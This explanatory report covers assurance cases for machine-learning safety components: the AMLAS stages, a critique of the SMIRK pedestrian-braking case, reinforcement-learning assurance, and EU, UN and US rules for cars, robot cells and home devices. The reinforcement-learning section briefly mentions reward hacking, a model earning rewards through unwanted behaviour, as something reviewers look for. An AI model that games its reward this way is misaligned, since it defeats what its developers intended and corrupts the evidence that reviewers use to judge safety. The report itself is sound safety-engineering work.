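An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts as claims, evidence and the arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. An assurance case can expose a mismatch between claim and evidence before release, such as using Waymo's city-street record to defend its freeway service.

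Suppose a robot-cell camera detects all 3,000 workers who enter during a test. This shows with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, but the factory needs to know that the arm will not injure anyone. To conclude that, the factory must assume that real workers behave like those in the test, that the arm stops within 0.3 seconds and that the camera still runs the tested model. A test report can easily omit these assumptions. An assurance case lists them next to their evidence, such as recordings from the real cell, a stopping test and a check of the model's signature, so the team can see which assumptions lack evidence.

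The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that the approach works only if the product operates in surroundings similar to those its designers considered. If the factory moves the robot cell under a skylight, the original assurance case no longer covers it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* explains how to build a safety assurance case for a trained model. At the end of each of its six stages, the team completes a standard argument with its own evidence.

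| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The product's safety requirements, and descriptions of the product, its surroundings and the model's role | The safety requirements that the model's component must meet | The hazard analysis overlooked something |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements, checked by experts or in simulation | A single score treats harmless and dangerous errors alike |
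| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements, and separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Some people or conditions are missing |
| 4. Learning | The requirements, development data and internal test data | The model, its test results and a log of design decisions | The model does well only on data like its training data |
| 5. Verification | The requirements, the model and the verification data | Results for every requirement, and a log of how the tests were kept independent | Developers have seen the verification data |
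| 6. Deployment | The model, the product's requirements and realistic scenarios | Test results for the whole product, and a log of expected errors | The simulator leaves out sensor noise, or nobody checks the assumptions in use |

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. In the guidance's example for stage 2, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph does less harm than misreading it as 70 mph, although both count as one error in an accuracy score. For stage 3, the guidance cites a model for predicting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. A model for reading eye scans made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

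The verification team in stage 5 should try to make the model fail. If the team shows the developers the images on which the model failed, they can train the model on those images, and the model may pass the next test without getting any better at similar images.

The six stages of AMLAS produce only part of a safety case. AMLAS assumes the requirements from stage 1 are correct and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole product. It also gives no detailed method for showing that the test equipment represents the real device or that the product stays safe in service. It covers security only where it affects safety, so a vacuum that sends its owner's pictures to a stranger would need a separate argument.

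### SMIRK, an open example

SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking prototype discussed earlier, has a published safety case that follows AMLAS. Markus Borg and a team from Swedish companies and research institutes built SMIRK for a driving simulator and also released its software and images. They chose very easy operating conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

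When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a trained detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes every check.

The second model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It usually rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a threshold. The team first gave it the whole camera image, but the background hid the differences between people and other objects. It now receives only the part inside the detector's box. SMIRK skips the check for objects closer than 10 metres, where the autoencoder could not reliably tell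 a cylinder from a person.

All the images came from the simulator, which offered eight human figures and five simple shapes. The team trained the detector on three of the figures and the cylinder, and reserved a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for verification. Engineers who had not helped to develop the model ran the verification tests on 208,884 images, with these results:

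| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK must also place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position and process ten images a second. It met both requirements easily, and its largest position error was 12.8 cm.

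### What the SMIRK results support

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* concludes that SMIRK meets every requirement, but its own figures contradict this. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain more. The measured share was 2.3%, but the results table compares it with a limit of 3%.

The check for unfamiliar inputs cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. About nine in ten of the additional misses were images of the construction worker, which the averages do not show. The paper does not give his miss rate within 50 metres, but its tables imply a rate above 8%, which exceeds the 7% limit. The paper examines children separately as the most difficult group, but SMIRK missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres.

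The check probably rejected the worker because he looked different from the three figures in the training data. An unfamiliar image can still show a person, and in SMIRK a rejection cancels the braking. SMIRK then ignores the rejected object for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection could be enough for the car to hit someone. The design makes some sense with an attentive driver, for whom false braking is the worse hazard, but it would be dangerous in a driverless car.

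Keeping the verification data separate helped reveal the problem. The same check added only 20 misses on the internal test data, where the figures wore ordinary clothes.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes, and repeated each with small random changes. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started too close for the car to stop. SMIRK never braked for a shape. The construction worker appeared in only four of the 25 scenarios, so these tests provide little evidence that SMIRK would not reject him.

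The developers acknowledge that the simulated data limit what the case can show. Little varied between scenes except the clouds, and only programmed objects appeared. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared a different one. SMIRK's success in ignoring cubes and cones is therefore weak evidence that it would ignore a deer. The team also excluded deliberate attacks, did not study how SMIRK would interact with a car's other assistance systems, and used Python, which it considers a poor choice for safety-critical software. The team warns that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

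The companies were also reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what. This is understandable in a research project, but a product's safety case should name the people responsible for its claims.

SMIRK is still a useful example because anyone can check its argument against its data. It also shows how much work an assurance case can take, since even this simple task required 34 kinds of document and data.

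### Matching the case to the harm

A robot vacuum does not need 34 documents. AMLAS recommends making verification more independent as the model becomes more critical, first by using separate data and then by using a separate team or organisation. The strength of the evidence should also depend on the possible harm. The two cases might look like this:

| | Robot vacuum | Robot-cell camera |
|---|---|---|
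| Main claim | No stranger can watch or steer the vacuum | The arm injures a worker at most once in a million hours |
| Important assumption | The server checks ownership on every request | The camera and the second sensor rarely miss the same person |
| Evidence | Attempts to reach one vacuum from another owner's account, and an outside security test of the server | Tests with crouching workers and glare, recordings from the real cell, and stopping and hardware tests |
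| Model's accuracy | 300 encounters with cables in a test flat | A measured miss rate for whole entries, including for each difficult condition |
| Reviewer | A colleague from another team | An outside organisation with its own test data and the power to refuse approval |
| When to review again | After a change to the server or updates | After a change to the model, camera, lighting or work routine |

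The vacuum's assurance case could fit on two pages and would mostly cover security. A missed cable is only a nuisance, so the maker can do its own testing of cable recognition.

The robot-cell case has to include the calculation that links its evidence to the claim. Suppose the arm moves slowly enough for PL d to apply, and workers enter six times an hour. The system may then miss at most one entry in 6 million. The camera and radar in the earlier example, which shared 5% of their failures, would miss about 300 times as many. Even if both sensors had passed all their own tests, the case would show that the system does not meet its claim.

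The factory could add a gate with a switch that limits the arm to a harmless speed while the gate is open. Much of the claim would then depend on the switch, whose failure rate is easier to establish. But the case would also depend on nobody staying inside the cell after the gate closes. The factory might therefore require someone to check the cell and press a reset button outside it before the arm speeds up.

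The camera can also run in the real cell for several months while the existing light barrier still controls the robot. The guidance calls this a shadow deployment. It provides realistic evidence without exposing workers to the camera's mistakes, although people may behave differently once the barrier is gone.

### Models that learn by trial and error or keep changing

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Such a model collects its own experience, so stage 3 produces plans for training, internal tests and verification instead of three fixed datasets. The developers record the reward formula, and reviewers look for ways the model earns rewards through unwanted behaviour. The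 log of expected errors covers sequences of actions, because an early action can cause a crash much later.

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination on at least 60% of missions, collide on no more than 10% and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 1,000 internal tests, it succeeded in 60.2%, collided in 7.56% and spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 250 tests that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3.

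The targeted tests were worthwhile, but the earlier results were weaker than they looked. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would match or beat those results in about one in 12 runs of 1,000 tests. An average of 15.94 steps also does not show that every mission took fewer than 20.

The paper's formulas for mathematically checking the requirements swap the codes for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle. As printed, they require the vehicle to collide on at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

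Lee and colleagues provide templates mainly for generative AI, whose developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. One type of argument compares the AI with an existing system when there is no agreed right answer. This could suit a factory that replaces a light barrier with a camera, but the claim that the camera is no worse than the barrier is weak unless the factory has measured how well the barrier works.

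Another of their templates handles updates by linking claims to current measurements. It would be useful for a driverless car, even though an embedded model usually changes only when its maker updates it. When Waymo changed how its cars predict other road users' behaviour in August 2025, an assurance case built from this template could have listed every claim that depended on those predictions, including the claim about stopping for school buses. Waymo would still have needed a test in which another car had stopped for the bus.

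### Confirmation bias and the lack of accident evidence

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a product is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this and overlook evidence against it. A neat diagram can also make a weak argument look complete.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had failed to identify the serious fire hazard. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. SMIRK's mistakes are far less serious, and nothing suggests bad faith, but they all favour the conclusion the team wanted to reach.

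Leveson's remedy is to have engineers try to show that the product is unsafe. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have developed a stricter form of assurance case, propose recording specific reasons why each claim might be false, along with the answer to each reason. For SMIRK, one such reason would be that the check for unfamiliar inputs might reject people in unusual clothes. The team would then have had to report the results for the construction worker separately.

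UL 4600, a US standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products first published in 2020, includes several safeguards of this kind. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe a design or a maximum miss rate. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for the maker to consider, and it requires an independent assessment. The maker must also choose indicators that show whether the claims still hold after release. For example, if the robot-cell case assumes six entries an hour and the door switch counts twelve, the factory has to redo its calculation.

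These safeguards have limits. A hazard list cannot include hazards that nobody has thought of, and a reviewer paid by the maker may hesitate to reject the case. A reviewer who sees only the evidence the maker has selected can check the argument but may never find a failure that the evidence leaves out. For products that can kill, the reviewer should therefore have access to all the test data and be able to order further tests.

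There is also little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Supporters can point to Britain's offshore oil industry, which has had to prepare them since the 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But the same reforms brought in a new regulator and other safety rules, so nobody can attribute later improvements to the safety cases alone. Serious accidents are so rare that comparing companies with and without safety cases would take many years.

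The lack of accident data is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to do without one. A maker without a safety case still relies on assumptions, and outsiders are less likely to find the false ones. Regulators could at least test how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in sample cases, such as a changed limit or a missing group of people, and counting how many the reviewers find.

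## Standards and laws in the three sectors

Standards such as ISO 26262 are voluntary unless a customer or a law requires them. Likewise, a reviewer who finds a mistake in a safety case can stop the product only if a contract or a law gives them that power. EU product laws usually set goals and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a maker follows a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

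### Three standards for one car

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's hardware and software, such as a flipped bit that makes a detector miss a cyclist. ISO 21448 covers insufficient performance when every part works as built, such as a detector missing a cyclist because of low sun.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the development team knows about them. The team looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a design weakness into dangerous behaviour. It then improves the design or restricts where the car may drive itself, and uses road tests and simulation to search for unknown hazardous scenarios. The maker chooses and justifies its own limit for the remaining risk.

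The specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which Hawkins used for his stop-sign example, adapts both standards to AI. It adds guidance on data, testing, assurance arguments and checks in service, but leaves the hazard analysis to the older standards. It also applies to some functions outside ISO 21448, such as AI that optimises an engine controller without needing a view of the road.

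The specification states that it can't give detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, because AI is used too widely and changes too fast. It asks for an argument specific to each project instead, so a supplier can't comply just by reaching a published miss rate.

A successor is at an early stage. In March 2026, ISO abandoned *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, a proposed set of general requirements. On 7 October 2026, it registered a new project, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define terms and concepts for a full international standard.

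ISO 26262 requires stricter review as the possible harm grows. At ASIL D, the person who assesses functional safety must be independent of the department that did the work. But the assessor may still work for the car maker, and only governments can ban a car from the road.

### Approval in Europe, recall in the United States

In the EU, an approval authority must approve each type of car before the maker can sell it. Many of the requirements it checks come from UN regulations, and countries that apply the same regulation accept one another's approvals under it.

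UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity. The approval authority first audits how the manufacturer manages security across its business, then examines each type of car. Protections must be proportionate to the risks the manufacturer identifies, so greater potential harm requires stronger protections, provided the manufacturer's analysis is honest. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024.

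UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). Unlike most rules for automated driving, it includes some exact tests. In its original version, if a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision when the time left before impact exceeds:

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

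Here *v* is the difference in speed. If the other car is 36 km/h (10 metres per second) slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, so the system must avoid a crash if the gap is more than about 12 metres. This applies only if the car cutting in has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no agency approves the cars before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars after they go on sale and order a recall if a car breaks a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. The federal standards do not include tests of how well a driverless car detects pedestrians or obeys traffic officers. States can also require permits, as California does.

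This difference affects software updates. Waymo did not need NHTSA's permission to install its August 2025 release, which introduced the school-bus fault. Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer must check whether an update affects the car's approval and, if it does, go back to the approval authority.

Approval can prevent harm before it happens, while a recall can only stop it from recurring. Approval also requires someone outside the company to read the safety argument. But an authority that reviewed the August release might well have missed the fault, since it appeared only when another car had stopped for the bus. Recall lets makers fix faults quickly. If a system's worst failures are too rare to find in tests, approval without monitoring would make it seem safer than it is. Relying on recall without approval leaves the public to discover faults first.

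### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for cars that drive themselves at Level 3 and above. The two sets are for different groups of countries, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an article by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve cars before sale, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which must each decide whether to adopt it as national law.

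As of December 2026, Regulation 185 does not yet bind anyone. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls it a draft and gives countries six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect about a month after it was published, which was too early for Regulation 185.

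Both sets of rules require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The maker needs an audited safety management system and a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and road trials. It must report serious events promptly and performance data every year. Authorities must be able to have a car switched off remotely. The rules assume that the car does not keep learning while it drives.

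The draft rules for autonomous vehicles contain few pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, similarly notes that the rules set no single performance figure.

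A competent and careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver used in Waymo's injury comparison. But nobody publishes an injury rate for competent and careful drivers, so each maker and authority will have to decide how to quantify the benchmark. In spring 2026, guidance on interpretation was still in draft, and experts were still discussing whether animals should count as road users. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

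### Factory robots and other machinery

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, the source of the definitions of harm and hazard given earlier, sorts AI in safety systems by what it does and by how well existing standards fit it. It calls the first scale usage levels:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety system | A camera model that stops the arm |
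| A2 | Works in a safety system without making its decisions | A model that warns of a failing sensor |
| B1, B2 | Helps only with development, for a function that can (B1) or cannot (B2) decide automatically | A tool that helps write the stop function's code |
| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A path planner that changes how often the arm must stop |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A parts-sorting model on a separate computer |

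The other scale has three technology classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but extra methods can fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody has identified suitable methods. A neural network that detects people would probably be in Class II if its conditions of use were narrow and well tested.

Usage levels do not measure the severity of harm. A camera that prevents a bruise and one that prevents a death are both A1, so the factory still needs a PL or SIL. The report is also only guidance, as the certification firm Nemko notes in *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. Some older standards forbid AI in safety functions.

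A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have more force. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 of the specification as a set of requirements for use with existing safety standards, which would give assessors requirements to check against. According to BSI, AI specialists and safety engineers are writing it together. The specification was still a draft in 2026. Comments on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April.

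The main standard for the robot itself is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the whole cell, including sensors and fences. The previous edition generally required PL d for safety functions, while the new one sets levels for individual functions. The new edition also has lighter requirements for robots that can do little damage, with a mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

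The EU Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The company that assembles the robot, camera and fence into a cell counts as the manufacturer and must assess the risks. For most machines it can also certify the result itself, but an outside body must always check safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A narrow reading covers only models that keep learning in the factory, while a broad one covers any behaviour a model learned from data, even if it stays fixed after release. The narrow reading fits the term better, and the risk is greater when a machine's behaviour can change after it has passed its tests.

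The two readings lead to nearly the same result for the robot-cell camera. Devices that detect people are on another list, and their makers may certify them without an outside body only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. Until such standards cover a trained detector, the camera needs an outside check under either reading. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machinery makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime and to take account of the state of science.

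The outside check therefore depends on the type of device and technology. A camera that slows a weak robot arm needs the same kind of check as one that stops a press, though the required performance level (PL) will differ. In the United States, no federal agency approves a robot cell before a factory uses it. The employer must keep the workplace safe, and OSHA, the federal safety agency, can inspect the site and fine the employer.

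### Connected products in the home

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all products that connect to a network, including factory equipment but not cars, which have their own rules. Makers must assess the security risks, design the product accordingly and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The product's class determines who checks this:

| Class | Examples | Check before sale |
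|---|---|---|
| Default | Robot vacuum, smart light bulb | The maker |
| Important, class I | Smart door lock, home security camera, baby monitor | The maker if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise usually an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewall, tamper-resistant microcontroller | An outside body |
| Critical | Smart meter gateway, smartcard | An outside body, or compulsory certification if the Commission demands it |

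The class depends on a product's core function. A robot vacuum's core function is cleaning, so it stays in the default class even if it carries a camera into bedrooms. A security camera fixed above the front door records much less of family life but gets a stricter check. The maker's risk assessment must still cover the vacuum's camera, but independent tests in Korea contradicted several makers' claims about vacuum security.

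The Act covers the kind of flaw that exposed DJI's vacuums, because it includes servers that a product needs for its functions if the maker is responsible for their software. Most duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 makers have had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The Ecovacs intrusions would have triggered this duty, but the DJI flaw probably would not have, because a well-meaning owner found and reported it.

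Until the main duties begin, the vacuum has to meet security rules under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive. These have applied since August 2025 and require internet-connected products to protect networks and personal data.

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, fills gaps in the more specific EU laws. It requires consumer products to be safe. Makers must analyse the risks, including those from learning functions and from attacks that could make a product dangerous, and authorities can order a recall. Because the regulation concerns health and safety, data protection law is the main law covering a stranger who spies through a product's camera.

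The US system for consumer products resembles the one for cars. CPSC does not approve a vacuum or a gun safe before sale, but a company must tell the agency within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Whether a hazard is substantial depends partly on how severe the injury could be and how many products have the defect, whereas an ASIL does not take the number of products into account.

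### How Article 15 of the AI Act reaches a product

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Makers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The system must tolerate errors and faults, for instance through a backup, and resist attacks such as tampered training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

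An AI system built into a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law requires an outside body to check that product. The AI that detects people through a lift's door camera would qualify. The AI in a robot vacuum normally would not, because nobody relies on the vacuum's camera for safety.

For some sectors, the AI Act applies only indirectly. It lists vehicles in Section B of Annex I, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 15, apply to products in that section. The Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

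The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, added machinery to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these rules should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change. Until then, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply with the Machinery Regulation.

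Article 15 therefore does not directly apply to any of the three example products, but it will shape the rules for the robot cell and probably those for the car. A maker who buys the same detector for a lift and a robot will face similar requirements under two laws.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as some biometric systems, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in its *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. They will apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028.

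Late standards were one reason for the delay. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and slow preparations by national authorities made the burden heavier than expected. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. The final law has fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Makers now know when the duties begin, but they may have to meet them before the standards are finished.

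### An appropriate level without a number

Article 15 gives no minimum accuracy, and a single figure for all products would work badly. If the law required every detector to find its object in 99.9% of images, it would ban Pai's sign detector, which can miss one image in ten and still meet a strict target if its misses are independent. The same law would allow a robot-cell camera that overlooks one worker in 1,000, which is thousands of times too many. The right figure depends on the hazard, the conditions and the other protections in the product.

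Because of this flexibility, a maker cannot be sure when a product is good enough, and two outside bodies could judge the same camera differently. A small company may spend money on tests that the assessor later rejects, while a careless company can choose whichever measure makes its model look best. Workers are inside the robot cell for two minutes of every hour, so a camera that always reports an empty cell is right 96.7% of the time. The maker could print that accuracy in the instructions, and a buyer might not realise that the camera never detects anyone.

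Other rules do include numbers. PL and SIL have hourly limits, and Regulation 157 has its formula for cars that cut in. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles mention an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 30 million hours without a death. These figures apply to a whole function or to one well-understood situation, where a number means the same thing for every maker.

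Leaving the number out of the AI Act was the right choice, but the standards should specify how a maker derives one. They could require the maker to state the hazard, the tolerable rate, the miss rate per encounter in each condition and the number of independent tests. An assessor could then reject the empty-cell camera at once, without the law having to set a single figure for both lifts and medical devices. Until such standards exist, a maker's best protection is to write down this calculation and agree it with the assessor before collecting the test data.

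The table shows the main rules for the three example products in December 2026:

| | Robot vacuum | Robot-cell camera | Car's road-scene detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law in force | General Product Safety Regulation, Radio Equipment Directive | Machinery Directive | Type approval, including UN Regulation 155, and 157 for automated lane keeping |
| EU law to come | Cyber Resilience Act, 11 December 2027 | Machinery Regulation, 20 January 2027; Cyber Resilience Act, 11 December 2027 | UN Regulation 185, end of January 2027 at the earliest |
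| Article 15 of the AI Act | Normally does not apply | Through the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 | Only through future vehicle rules |
| Main voluntary standards | ETSI EN 303 645 | ISO 10218, ISO 13849-1, IEC 62443 | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Who checks before sale in the EU | Usually the maker | An outside body, unless harmonised standards cover the device | The approval authority |
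| Who acts in the United States | CPSC, after sale | OSHA, in the workplace | NHTSA, after sale; states can require permits |
| What grows with the possible harm | The maker's risk assessment and protections, but not the outside check | The required PL | The ASIL, the independence of the review and the security measures |
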